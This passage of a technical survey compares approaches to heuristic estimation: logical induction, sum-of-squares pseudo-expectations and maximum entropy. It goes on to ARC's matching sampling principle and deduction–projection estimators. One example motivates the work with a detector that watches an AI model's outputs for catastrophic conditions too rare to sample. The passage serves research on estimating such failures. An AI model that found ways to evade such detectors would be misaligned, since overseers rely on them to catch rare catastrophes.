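Logicians and computer scientists worked on related problems before ARC set out to find a heuristic estimator. The main candidates from that work are coherent probabilities over logical sentences, logical induction, sum-of-squares pseudo-expectations and maximum entropy. Each has some of the desired properties, but none is an efficient estimator that presumes independence and revises its estimates when someone supplies a heuristic argument.

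### Coherent probabilities over sentences

An assignment P of probabilities to the sentences of a formal theory is coherent if P(φ) = 1 whenever the theory proves φ, P(φ) = 0 whenever it refutes φ, and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever it proves that φ and ψ can't both be true. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of making every sentence true or false.

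A coherent P must assign probability 0 or 1 to any statement that a calculation can settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a coherent P must give this fact the same probability as 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, it would assign the sum of the twenty digits from √101 to √120 the value 78 from the start, and never the estimate 90.

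No algorithm can calculate such probabilities. If one could, even to within 1/4, it would separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved this impossible. For formulas in a finite number of true-or-false variables, coherence alone is easy to achieve but worthless. We could pick one assignment of values and give each formula probability 1 if it holds there and 0 if it doesn't. If we also require a positive probability for every formula that has a solution, we could use the probabilities to determine which formulas have one, and that problem is NP-hard.

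Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, look for coherent priors that can learn general laws from examples. They use two further conditions. The Gaifman condition makes the probability of "φ(n) holds for every n" the limit, as N grows, of the probability that the first N cases hold. The other condition, named after Cournot, gives a positive probability to sentences that could be true. Then

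P(all cases hold | first N hold) = P(all cases hold) / P(first N hold),

and this tends to 1 because the denominator shrinks towards the numerator, which is positive.

In their strongest forms the two conditions conflict. For example, the usual axioms of arithmetic can't refute the statement that they are inconsistent, so the strong Cournot condition requires that statement to have positive probability. But for each number n, the axioms prove that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction, so the Gaifman condition requires the same statement to have probability 0. Hutter and colleagues prove that some priors satisfy the Gaifman condition and a weaker version of Cournot's. However, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the prior Hutter and colleagues propose.

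Demski's own 2012 prior does have such an algorithm. It builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, favouring short ones and skipping any that contradict those already chosen. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. But the guesses become coherent only in the limit, which guarantees little about them at any particular time. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a method that is coherent in the limit could assign 100% probability to a program outputting 0, and also 100% to it outputting 1, until the program finishes running.

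Gaifman's later proposal, from 2004, is closer to a heuristic estimator. It requires coherence only within a limited set of sentences and relative to a limited amount of deduction, so we can be unsure of a digit we haven't calculated. But many probability assignments are coherent in this weaker sense, and the requirement does not itself select the one that presumes independence.

None of these theories treats a heuristic argument as a reason to change a probability. The argument for the twin prime conjecture combines theorems with a presumption of independence. A fully coherent prior already gives the theorems probability 1, so conditioning on them changes nothing, and the prior has no rule for what to presume.

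### Logical induction

Logical induction requires that no simple strategy can make unlimited money by betting against the probabilities, but it doesn't require the probabilities to be coherent at any particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices change daily while a theorem-prover adds to a list of theorems.

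A trader is an algorithm that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, as a function of the prices. On day n, it must run in time polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed bound, while the highest grows without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), other definitions of efficiency would also work in place of polynomial time.

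Traders can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5. If "φ or ψ" is then proved, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every truth assignment consistent with what has been proved. A market that kept offering these prices would lose without limit, so a logical inductor has to correct them.

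The amounts traded must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price on the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" by buying whenever the price was below 50 cents and selling whenever it wasn't. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must have a price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor for any theorem-prover. Their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader has essentially no profitable trade.

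"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics, and proves that its algorithm has versions of the first twelve. For instance, if an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, the price the algorithm assigns to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the proof won't appear until much later. If the price stayed below 1 − ε infinitely often, a trader could keep buying, wait for the proofs and gain at least ε each time.

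The inductor can also learn frequencies. For example, some decimal digits of π are so far out that nobody can predict them in time. If 10% of the digits in a sequence of these are 7s, and no efficient rule based on the prices can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency, then the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10%. For pairs of such digits, the price of "both are 7s" tends to 1% if 1% of the pairs are double 7s and the pairs are just as unpredictable. The presumption of independence gives the same answer, but the inductor reaches it by fitting the observed results instead of multiplying the two digits' probabilities.

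It could come to rely on heuristic arguments in the same way. For example, a trader could use the Hardy–Littlewood formula to predict the number of twin prime pairs in one range after another. It would buy shares in "there are more than m pairs in this range" when the formula implies they are underpriced, and sell them when it implies they are overpriced. As the counts come in, the trader profits wherever the prices differ from the formula's predictions and the formula is right. The prices therefore have to move towards those predictions.

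Christiano and colleagues object that the inductor would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone pointed out the heuristic argument. It would first need to observe that such arguments predict well. A proof verifier can accept the first proof written in a new style because it checks each step, and a heuristic estimator should be able to do the same for an unfamiliar kind of argument.

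There is a good case that track records are enough. Suppose an ideal heuristic estimator exists, and an efficient program can find arguments for it. A trader could then run the estimator and bet on its results, so over a long sequence of questions the market could not keep making errors that this trader would profit from. We would get much of the estimator's benefit without having to discover it. Track records are also a large part of why people trust heuristic arguments. Mathematicians believe the corrected formula for twin primes partly because it closely matches the counts. Christiano and colleagues agree that we are in the same position as the inductor, trying to understand a kind of reasoning that often seems to predict well.

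This works only if there are many similar questions and someone eventually learns the answers. Garrabrant and colleagues' strongest result about unbiased prices requires that an efficient program can compute the earlier answers in a sequence before the market prices the next one. There would be few such answers for the rare neural-network failures that concern ARC. Garrabrant and colleagues also say their algorithm is impractical, with poor bounds on how soon its good properties appear.

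A successful logical inductor also would not show us what makes an argument good. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true. The network might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to know what it would have learned. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues made the same distinction, calling logical induction inductive because it gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far.

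Logical induction does achieve a version of iterated estimation, a property that researchers have struggled to formalise for heuristic estimators. Over time, its estimate of its own future estimate approaches its present one. This follows from the ban on exploitation, without any special rule for expressions about the inductor itself. Its expected values also become linear over time.

### Sum-of-squares pseudo-expectations

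The next candidate is linear and respects a large class of proofs exactly, not just in the limit. A pseudo-expectation of degree d is a function L that assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most d in the variables x₁, ..., xₙ. It has to satisfy three rules:

- L(1) = 1.
- L(ap + bq) = aL(p) + bL(q) for all constants a and b.
- L(p²) ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most d/2.

If the variables satisfy equations such as x² = 1, L must also assign 0 to every multiple of x² − 1 within its degree limit.

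The true expected value under any distribution satisfies these rules. So do some functions that don't come from a distribution. Let x, y and z each be +1 or −1, let L give each variable the value 0, and let L(xy) = L(yz) = L(xz) = −1/2. These values satisfy the rules for degree 2, and

L((x + y + z)²) = 3 + 2 × (−3/2) = 0.

But x + y + z is always odd, so its square is at least 1. We can detect the mistake at degree 4. Writing s for xy + yz + xz and using x² = y² = z² = 1, we find that

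(x + y + z)² − 1 = 2(1 + s) = (1 + s)²/2.

The right-hand side is half a square, so every pseudo-expectation of degree 4 gives (x + y + z)² a value of at least 1.

Respect for proofs, which cumulant propagation lacks, follows from the definition of a pseudo-expectation L. If a proof writes f as a sum of squares of polynomials of degree at most d/2, then L(f) is a sum of nonnegative numbers. This holds for every such proof, whether or not anyone has supplied it.

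For a fixed degree, semidefinite programming can find a pseudo-expectation L to high precision in polynomial time. The matrix of L's values on products of pairs of terms must be positive semidefinite. At degree 2, finding L means filling in missing covariances. At degree 4, with 1,000 variables, the matrix has about 500,000 rows, so this is far from the fast method that ARC wanted.

The definition also doesn't determine a unique L. If x and y are each +1 or −1 and L(x) = L(y) = 0, then L(xy) can be any number from −1 to 1 at degree 2. Presuming independence would give 0, but a general-purpose solver may return another value. Adding constraints can remove this ambiguity. For the circuit (z1 AND z2) AND (z1 AND z3), let variables a and b stand for the inner gates. If we require L to treat the inputs as fair, independent bits, then at degree 4 the equations a = z1z2 and b = z1z3 force L(ab)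 = L(z1z2z3) = 1/8. In larger circuits, many values remain undetermined.

In 2016 Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced **pseudo-calibration**, a way to choose L for the planted clique problem. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. In a random graph with n vertices, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2, the largest clique has at most about 2 log₂ n vertices, or 27 if n is 10,000. To show that low-degree sum-of-squares proofs can't rule out much larger cliques, they needed a pseudo-expectation that behaves as if the graph contained one.

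They compared the random graph with a planted one, in which each vertex joins a hidden set with probability k/n and we then add every missing edge within that set. Let xᵢ be 1 if vertex i is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. For each simple function f of the graph and each low-degree polynomial p in these variables, pseudo-calibration requires

average of L(p) × f over random graphs = average of p × f over planted graphs.

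This makes L look right to every test f in the chosen class. It resembles multiaccuracy, except that the two sides use different distributions.

To solve for L, let g_e be +1 if edge e is present and −1 if it is absent. For a set S of vertices, the solution is

L(product of xᵢ over S) = Σ (k/n)^m(T) × (product of g_e over T).

The sum runs over sets T of possible edges, and m(T) is the number of vertices that belong to S or touch an edge in T. We keep only the sets with m(T) below some limit. The power of k/n appears because, in a planted graph, the edges in T carry information about the hidden set only when all their endpoints are in it.

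The term with no edges is (k/n) raised to the number of vertices in S, which is the estimate we get by presuming that vertices join the clique independently. The other terms correct it. For two vertices i and j, the first correction gives

L(xᵢxⱼ) ≈ (k/n)² × (1 + g_ij).

This doubles the default if the two vertices are joined and reduces it to 0 if they aren't, because unjoined vertices can't belong to the same clique. If n = 10,000 and k = 50, the default for a single vertex is 0.5%. Including the terms for its own edges raises the estimate to about 1% if the vertex has 5,100 neighbours instead of the typical 5,000.

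This method assumes independence by default and revises that assumption systematically, but someone had to supply the planted distribution. A general estimator would need one for every expression. Proving that the formula satisfies the third rule, L(p²) ≥ 0, is also hard. Barak and colleagues proved it, with high probability over random graphs, for cliques of size nearly √n at any fixed degree.

Christiano and colleagues compare their goal with Barak's question of whether an algorithm can produce estimates that look reasonable to a large class of formal observers chosen in advance. In a heuristic estimator, the arguments play the role of observers, and the estimate has to look reasonable only to the arguments the estimator has received. Christiano and colleagues hope this narrower requirement will let an estimator handle a much wider range of observers.

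### Maximum entropy

The entropy argument for independence suggests a general rule, which is to use the distribution with the most entropy among those that satisfy the known facts. Because this is an actual probability distribution, its expected values are linear, the expected value of a square is never negative, and probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

For variables with a finite number of values, a maximum-entropy distribution exists whenever the facts are consistent. If the facts are the expected values of functions f₁, ..., f_m, it usually has the form

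p(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + ... + λ_m f_m(x)) / Z,

where we choose the weights λ to match the facts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For n bits, Z is a sum of 2ⁿ terms.

We can't avoid this difficulty in general. Suppose we know only that each clause of a logical formula is true. The maximum-entropy distribution then gives every solution the same probability, 1/N, where N is the number of solutions. If we could calculate the probability of each variable's value, we could fix the variables one at a time, each at its more likely value given those already fixed, and multiply these probabilities. The product would be 1/N, so we would have counted the solutions, which is #P-hard.

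Maximum entropy estimates can be computed efficiently in some special cases, such as when the covariances form a tree. Christiano and colleagues found another case involving permanents of positive semidefinite matrices. Estimating such a permanent by summing a few of its terms can give a negative number, even though the permanent is never negative. Each term corresponds to a permutation, a way of matching rows to columns. If the chosen permutations commute (applying any two of them in either order gives the same result), one can construct random variables whose correlations are those terms. Maximum entropy then gives a better estimate than the partial sum, but they don't know how to extend this to other sets of permutations.

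For variables that can take any real value, there may be no maximum-entropy distribution, as in the earlier example with a missing sixth cumulant. Even a slightly nonzero third moment can cause this. If X has mean 0 and variance 1, the rule gives a Gaussian, for which E[X⁴] = 3. If we then learn that E[X³] = 0.1, a very rare, very large value can supply the 0.1 with almost no loss of entropy, so our estimate of E[X⁴] would change from 3 to infinity.

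Facts that should be irrelevant can also change the rule's answer, much as the choice of terms did in the bird example. If we know nothing about a statement A, the rule gives it probability 1/2. Learning only that some new statement D implies A raises this to 2/3, even though every statement is implied by some other one, as A is by "A and B". If we then define D as "A and B", the probability of A returns to 1/2.

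| Candidate | Linear | Respects proofs | Presumes independence | Use of heuristic arguments | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent prior | Yes | Yes | Not in general | None | No, not computable |
| Logical inductor | In the limit | In the limit | Only if it learns to | By track record | No, computable but impractical |
| Pseudo-expectation of degree d | Yes | Sum-of-squares proofs up to degree d | Only with an added rule, such as pseudo-calibration | No general rule | Polynomial time for fixed d |
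| Maximum entropy | Yes, if a maximum exists | Yes, if a maximum exists | Yes | Only as facts about the distribution | Not in general |

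## Do more arguments bring the estimate closer to the truth?

Even an ideal heuristic estimator can't guarantee that every valid argument will move its estimate towards the true value. A logical inductor improves because it eventually receives the answers to earlier questions, but a heuristic estimator has only the arguments it is given. Christiano and colleagues describe a simple sum that shows why a valid argument may not improve the estimate.

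Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we know nothing else about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

The proof still helps on average. If B and C are like fair coin tosses, the proof reduces the error in three cases out of four and increases it in the other, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. Someone who chooses which terms to calculate without regard to their values can therefore expect to improve the estimate, but someone who chooses them by value can make it much worse. In a sum of 10,000 such terms, about 5,000 are +1, and the total is typically within 100 or so of zero. Someone who points out only the +1s can push the estimate to about 5,000, even though every argument they make is valid.

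### Selected terms, debates and proved bounds

Infinite sums can be worse. Consider

X = f(1)/1^s + f(2)/2^s + f(3)/3^s + ...,

where s is between 1/2 and 1, and each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. The estimator learns a value of f only when someone calculates it. If the signs behave like coin tosses and s = 2/3, X has a variance of about 3.6, so the series converges with probability 1, usually to something within a few units of zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones. By calculating about 150,000 positive terms, someone can raise the estimate to 100. Someone else can then bring it down to −100, and neither side ever runs out of terms.

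We might try to solve this with a debate, in which one side argues for a high value, the other for a low value, and they take turns. This fails if one side's arguments are more efficient. Let each f(x) be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that it still averages zero, and let each argument calculate one term. Both sides do best to present their earliest unused terms, which are the largest. The k-th value of 2 occurs near x = 3k and the k-th value of −1 near x = 3k/2, so round k changes the estimate by about

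2/(3k)^s − 1/(3k/2)^s = ((2 − 2^s)/3^s) × 1/k^s.

This is positive because s is less than 1, and its sum over all k is infinite. For s = 2/3, the estimate passes 100 after about five million rounds, although X is probably within a few units of zero. The side arguing for a low value has twice as many terms available but can present only one per turn.

Proving a bound on X doesn't guarantee that the estimate settles either. In the earlier example with signs of +1 and −1 and s = 2/3, we can replace any running total above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1, and define X as the limit of these clipped totals, or their upper limit if they don't converge. X then provably lies between −1 and 1. If someone presents terms adding up to less than −100, the estimate should be very close to −1, because the remaining terms have almost no chance of making up the difference. Further terms can bring the unclipped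 total above 100 and the estimate close to 1, and the estimate can keep swinging like this forever.

Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate can still be reasonable if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. If we know that someone chose an argument to make the estimate as high as possible, we should also consider that they found no stronger one. That requires reasoning about where arguments come from, which a heuristic estimator does not do.

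They also think the problem is limited to badly behaved quantities. In the infinite sums above, the sizes of the terms add up to infinity. If the weights were 1/x² instead, the terms after the first hundred could together change the sum by at most 0.01, so selecting among them would hardly matter. They think a similar condition might guarantee convergence for other quantities, but they don't know how to define it. They also find it disappointing that a proved bound is not enough.

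This reply would fail if someone could choose arguments that keep the estimate of an arbitrary quantity from settling. No estimator could then pass the test with held-out examples, because the test requires the estimate to stay close to the expected answer whatever other arguments are present. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would cast doubt on the whole project.

Even for well-behaved quantities, the test seems to need a limit on the length of the other arguments. The Hardy–Littlewood formula predicts about 5 × 10⁷² twin prime pairs below 2^256. Under the deductive rule, each listed pair adds almost 1 to the estimate, so a complete list would double it. Nobody could write such a list, but the formal statement of the test doesn't exclude it.

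### Soundness and completeness

A weaker requirement is that arguments never permanently rule out a true statement. Suppose that, beyond some point, p + 2 were composite for every prime p anyone checked. Nobody would keep expecting new twin primes at the predicted rate. But would there have to be a heuristic argument, so far overlooked, for why twin primes had stopped appearing?

Write G(φ | Π) for the estimated probability of a statement φ. Christiano and colleagues call φ heuristically plausible if there is some fixed ε > 0 such that, whatever arguments the estimator has received, further arguments can raise the probability of φ above ε. In symbols,

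inf over Π of (sup over Π′ containing Π of G(φ | Π′)) > 0.

An estimator is sound if every true statement is plausible. So if arguments lower a sound estimator's probability for a statement to 0 and no further arguments can raise it again, the statement must be false.

The default estimate for a statement about every n is usually 0, so for every true statement of this kind, a sound estimator needs an argument that exceptions become very unlikely as n grows. To prove an estimator sound, we would have to show that no such statement is true purely by coincidence. Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for an interesting estimator.

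There are also trivial ways to be sound:

- The estimator never assigns probability 0 without a disproof. Many existing methods for assigning probabilities to sentences have this property.
- It defers to the longest argument, so a longer argument for φ can always defeat an argument against it.
- It accepts inductive evidence, for instance by giving a 50% chance to a statement that holds in the first 10¹⁰⁰ cases.
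- It always leaves some probability for structure that nobody has noticed, even if there is none.

Soundness is therefore interesting only for deductive estimators that have other desirable properties. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that the probability of a true k-bit statement should stay above ε × 2^(−k), for some small constant ε. We can't ask for much more, because exactly one of the 2^k possible claims about the first k bits of a patternless number is true, and an estimator can only guess which.

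An estimator is complete if, for every true statement, some arguments bring the statement's probability as close to 1 as we like and keep it there, whatever arguments are added later. No estimator can be complete. Let S be the sentence "no arguments can bring the probability of S arbitrarily close to 1 and keep it there". Completeness fails whether S is true or false. If S is true, no arguments can establish it. If S is false, some arguments keep the probability of S near 1, and so keep the probability of the true statement "not S" near 0.

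Soundness can still hold, because S could be true while its probability settles at 99%, with the last 1% representing the estimator's doubt about its own soundness. For a more direct challenge, let T be the sentence "arguments can push the probability of T arbitrarily close to 0 and keep it there". Soundness fails if T is true, but T can be false. Its probability might swing up and down forever as new arguments arrive, so that neither T nor its negation is ever ruled out.

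(Christiano and colleagues also claim to rule out a weaker kind of completeness, in which further arguments can always bring the probability of a true statement back to 1. Their proof overlooks this kind of endless swing. An estimator that defers to the longest argument is complete in the weaker sense.)

### Do striking regularities have reasons?

The hope for a sound deductive estimator rests on a belief, shared by many mathematicians, that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (*Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*, 2023). On his account, someone who calls an unproved statement "probably true" is judging that there is unlikely to be a reason for it to fail.

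For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often, or even that they aren't all 0s and 1s from some point on. By the principle, any bias would need a reason. The first 62.8 trillion digits show no bias, so the reason would have to take effect only after them, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine such a reason.

Unexpected reasons do exist. The number e^(π√163) is

262537412640768743.99999999999925...,

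which is less than 10⁻¹² away from a whole number. To someone who doesn't know the relevant number theory, this looks like an astonishing accident. But the number is the sum of a series that begins with 640320³ and 744, and all its other terms are tiny. Here a pattern continues for a while and then stops, whereas a bias in π would have to start very late. Gowers suggests that, on average, larger coincidences are easier to explain. In 2025 ARC proposed a related "computational no-coincidence" conjecture, roughly that whenever a circuit has a certain extremely unlikely property, there is a short explanation that a computer can check efficiently.

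Gowers applies his principle only to reasonably natural statements, so it supports soundness only in part. Christiano and colleagues predict that if mathematicians thoroughly investigate an unexplained regularity, they will very likely find a heuristic explanation within months or years rather than decades. The record on timing is mixed, since Chebyshev's bias now has such an explanation, but Christiano and colleagues believe it took many decades to find.

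They estimated that more than 75% of open conjectures in number theory have a convincing heuristic argument, which provides some further support. They thought a specialist could find one for more than 90%, since most of the exceptions were hard to assess without expertise. But with no formal standard for such arguments, they couldn't measure how often equally convincing ones support false conclusions. Mathematicians also often propose a conjecture because a heuristic argument suggests it, so the choice of problems may make the method look more reliable than it is.

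### Statements that may be true for no reason

Some statements may be true only because the odds favour them. In *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, Dyson (2005) proposed that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. If the digits of large powers of 2 are effectively random, the chance of any exception is less than one in a billion. Dyson argued that the same randomness makes the statement unprovable, because a proof would have to use some non-random property of the digits. If we replace powers of 5 with powers of 3, such a property does give a proof, because reversing a number's digits doesn't change whether 3 divides it, and 3 never divides a power of 2.

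Nobody has shown that Dyson's statement lacks a proof, and someone may yet find a useful property of the digits. Aaronson (2026), in *The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2*, lists the statement among several conjectures that seem hopeless to prove for the same reason that they seem true. He treats Fermat's last theorem as an exception. It looked almost certain on statistical grounds for exponents of 4 and above, but Wiles proved it using deep connections unrelated to those grounds.

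Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, gives a simple rule for moving between whole numbers: 2k goes to 3k, 4k + 1 goes to 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 goes to 3k − 1. Starting from 8, the sequence runs 12, 18, 27, 20, 30 and so on, and Conway asks whether it ever returns to 8. If each number is equally likely to be odd or even, a step multiplies it by about 3/2 half the time and 3/4 the other half, so the numbers typically grow by about 6% per step. After 200,000 steps they exceed 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Conway believes that the sequence never returns, that nobody can prove this, and that nobody can prove that it is unprovable.

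Conway also reports some evidence against the random model. In the sequence from 82, the numbers once fell by a factor of about 76,000 over 227 steps, when he would have expected them to grow by a factor of nearly 2¹⁹. But one fall of this size isn't surprising in the 120,000 forward steps he plotted across six sequences. In the random model, a step leaves the reciprocal of the number unchanged on average, because 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 4/3 = 1, so the chance of ever falling by a factor of F from a given point is at most 1/F. By the same rule, the chance of falling from 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ back to 8 is less than 10⁻⁴⁹⁹⁹.

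These examples don't refute soundness, because a heuristic argument gives each statement a probability close to 1, even without a proof. They don't violate Gowers's principle either, because the coincidence would be an exception to the statement. Christiano and colleagues expect unprovable truths of this kind to be common. They think mathematicians prove as much as they do because simple definitions usually have plenty of structure and mathematicians avoid subjects that lack it. A counterexample to soundness would have to be an improbable statement that is true for no reason, as would happen if there were, for no reason, only finitely many twin primes.

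The best candidate they know of is the consistency of a strong system of axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The default heuristic estimate also counts against consistency, because there are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely will. If ZFC is consistent, there must therefore be some argument for its consistency that raises a sound estimator's estimate.

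Christiano and colleagues consider two arguments about whether the axioms of ZFC are consistent. The first starts from the way ZFC builds larger and larger sets by repeating a few operations. If this process reaches a set that is closed under all of those operations, that set is a model of the axioms, so the axioms can't contradict one another. An inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set, would guarantee that such a set exists, but Christiano and colleagues have no idea whether it is heuristically plausible that there is one.

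The second argument uses the fact that any contradiction would involve only finitely many axioms. ZFC proves that every finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof within ZFC. If an estimator treats the existence of a convincing argument as a reason for belief, even when nobody has presented the argument, it would conclude that each finite set is almost surely consistent. Since there are only countably many finite sets, it could then conclude that all of them are almost surely consistent, and therefore that ZFC is too.

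An ordinary proof system can't establish its own reliability in this way, because by Löb's theorem it can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The theorem doesn't seem to apply to an estimator that treats such arguments as open to revision. But nobody has specified an estimator precisely enough to determine whether it would accept either argument, and Christiano and colleagues think it is too early to say whether consistency is a counterexample.

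## What can recent estimators do that sampling cannot?

No one can guarantee that a universal heuristic estimator will be accurate, but researchers can prove such guarantees for estimators designed for one family of problems. In 2025 ARC narrowed its work to such estimators. According to its *Competing with sampling*, the new goal is to estimate a neural network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

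For example, suppose a detector reads an AI model's outputs and signals a catastrophe if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a signal is 10⁻¹⁸. A sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. If we instead estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, we need about a million runs per condition, or 3 × 10⁶ in total. This estimate is very rough, because each condition would occur about once. With 3 × 10⁸ runs in total, the typical error would fall to about 17%.

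We can't learn from these runs that the conditions are independent. If they are, both hold only once in 10¹² runs, which is too rare for us to check. If the second condition always held when the first did, the true probability could be a million times higher.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns functions M_θ(c, x), such as a neural network with parameters θ. We average over the random input x while a second input c, the context, stays fixed. The principle states that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has a piece of advice π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for all ε > 0:

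1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as running M_θ 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random contexts,

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the mean squared error we would get by averaging 1/ε² random samples, so ordinary sampling meets the first two conditions. Only the third condition makes the conjecture nontrivial, and ARC still has no formal definition of it.

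Without the context c, the advice could just state the average output. The advice has to help with a randomly chosen c, and there are usually far too many contexts to list all the answers. ARC doesn't require accuracy on every context, because c could encode an arbitrary computer program whose structure the advice doesn't describe.

ARC expects a mechanistic estimator to do much better than sampling on highly structured functions, but sometimes it can do only slightly better. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, only the first ten matter, and its outputs on the 1,024 settings of those ten bits follow no pattern. The advice tells the estimator which bits matter. The estimator then checks m of the settings and presumes that the rest average 1/2. Its mean squared error, averaged over circuits of this kind, is (1,024 − m)/(4 × 1,024²), whereas a sampler's is 1/(4m). The ratio of the two is

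m(1,024 − m)/1,024².

The estimator's error is largest relative to the sampler's at m = 512, where it is a quarter of the sampler's. With only ten checks, it is about 1% of the sampler's, because the presumption of 1/2 is already a good guess.

This goal is much less ambitious than the one from 2022. Each architecture can have its own estimator, which receives one piece of advice instead of a set of arguments to merge. The estimator needn't respect arbitrary proofs, or even check that the advice is true. ARC justifies dropping this check with the example of a training process that tries many random values of θ and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. There may be no short proof that the average is high, so the advice may have to include this fact without proof. If the estimator had to verify its advice, ARC would want to multiply its allowed running time by the length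 of θ, which is impractical for a large network.

In exchange, ARC can now measure progress by comparing an estimator with sampling, either by experiment or by proof. Previously, it had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough.

### Deduction–projection estimators

ARC first tested the principle on problems with random contexts and no parameters, where the estimator needs no advice. In the problems that the Alignment Research Center describes, M is a product of k simple factors:

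M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) F(c₂, x) ... F(c_k, x).

A deduction–projection estimator builds this product one factor at a time. The deduction step computes the exact product of the current function and the next factor. The projection step replaces the result with a simpler function, so the description doesn't grow exponentially.

For example, take k random unit vectors v₁, ..., v_k in n dimensions. What is the probability that a random point x has a nonnegative dot product with all of them? Each vector defines a half-space, and x has to lie in every one. Presuming independence gives 2^(−k). To improve on this, let x be a standard Gaussian vector, and let hᵢ(x) be 1 if x lies in the i-th half-space and 0 otherwise. Suppose the projection step keeps only constants and linear terms. The best approximation of this form to h₁ is

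1/2 + a(v₁ · x), where a = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

Write ρ₁₂ for the dot product of v₁ and v₂. If we multiply by h₂ and again take the best linear approximation, we get

1/4 + ρ₁₂/(2π) + (a/2)(v₁ · x + v₂ · x).

Multiplying by h₃ and taking the average gives the estimate for three half-spaces:

1/8 + (ρ₁₂ + ρ₁₃ + ρ₂₃)/(4π).

The exact answer has the same form, with arcsin ρ in place of each ρ. For dot products of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.1409 and the exact probability is 0.1412. A sampler would need about 1.6 million samples to make its typical error this small. With more half-spaces, products such as ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ also matter, and capturing them requires higher-degree polynomials.

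The projection should discard the parts that will matter least once we multiply in the remaining factors. We can identify those parts without examining the factors, because we know the distribution they come from. The product of the remaining factors is between 0 and 1, so its average square is at most 1. Because the vectors point in random directions, each degree's share of that average square is spread evenly, on average, over the independent polynomials of that degree. There are roughly n^d/d! of these for degree d, so each gets at most about d!/n^d. Individual high-degree polynomials therefore matter little, and ARC keeps only polynomials up to the largest degree d for which n^d is at most 1/ε².

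For random half-spaces, ARC reports a smaller expected squared error than sampling, in time of order k(log 1/ε)²/ε² rather than kn/ε². With n = 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.001 (a million samples), this is about 20 times faster, ignoring constant factors. Finding the polynomials by ordinary regression would have been far too slow, because its running time grows like 1/ε⁴. ARC avoided this by using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when x is Gaussian.

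The Alignment Research Center also roughly matched or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating how many assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Its method still does worse than sampling at estimating permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. Matching sampling is trivial, however, if the entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, because the n! products in the permanent are then uncorrelated and have mean 0. Guessing 0 for their average gives a mean squared error of 1/n!. A sampler would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products to do as well for a 20 × 20 matrix.

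### Wide random networks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function to each number in the result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The length n of the list is the network's width, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. Wu and colleagues draw the weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, as is standard before training. They then estimate that particular network's average output over standard Gaussian inputs without running it on any input.

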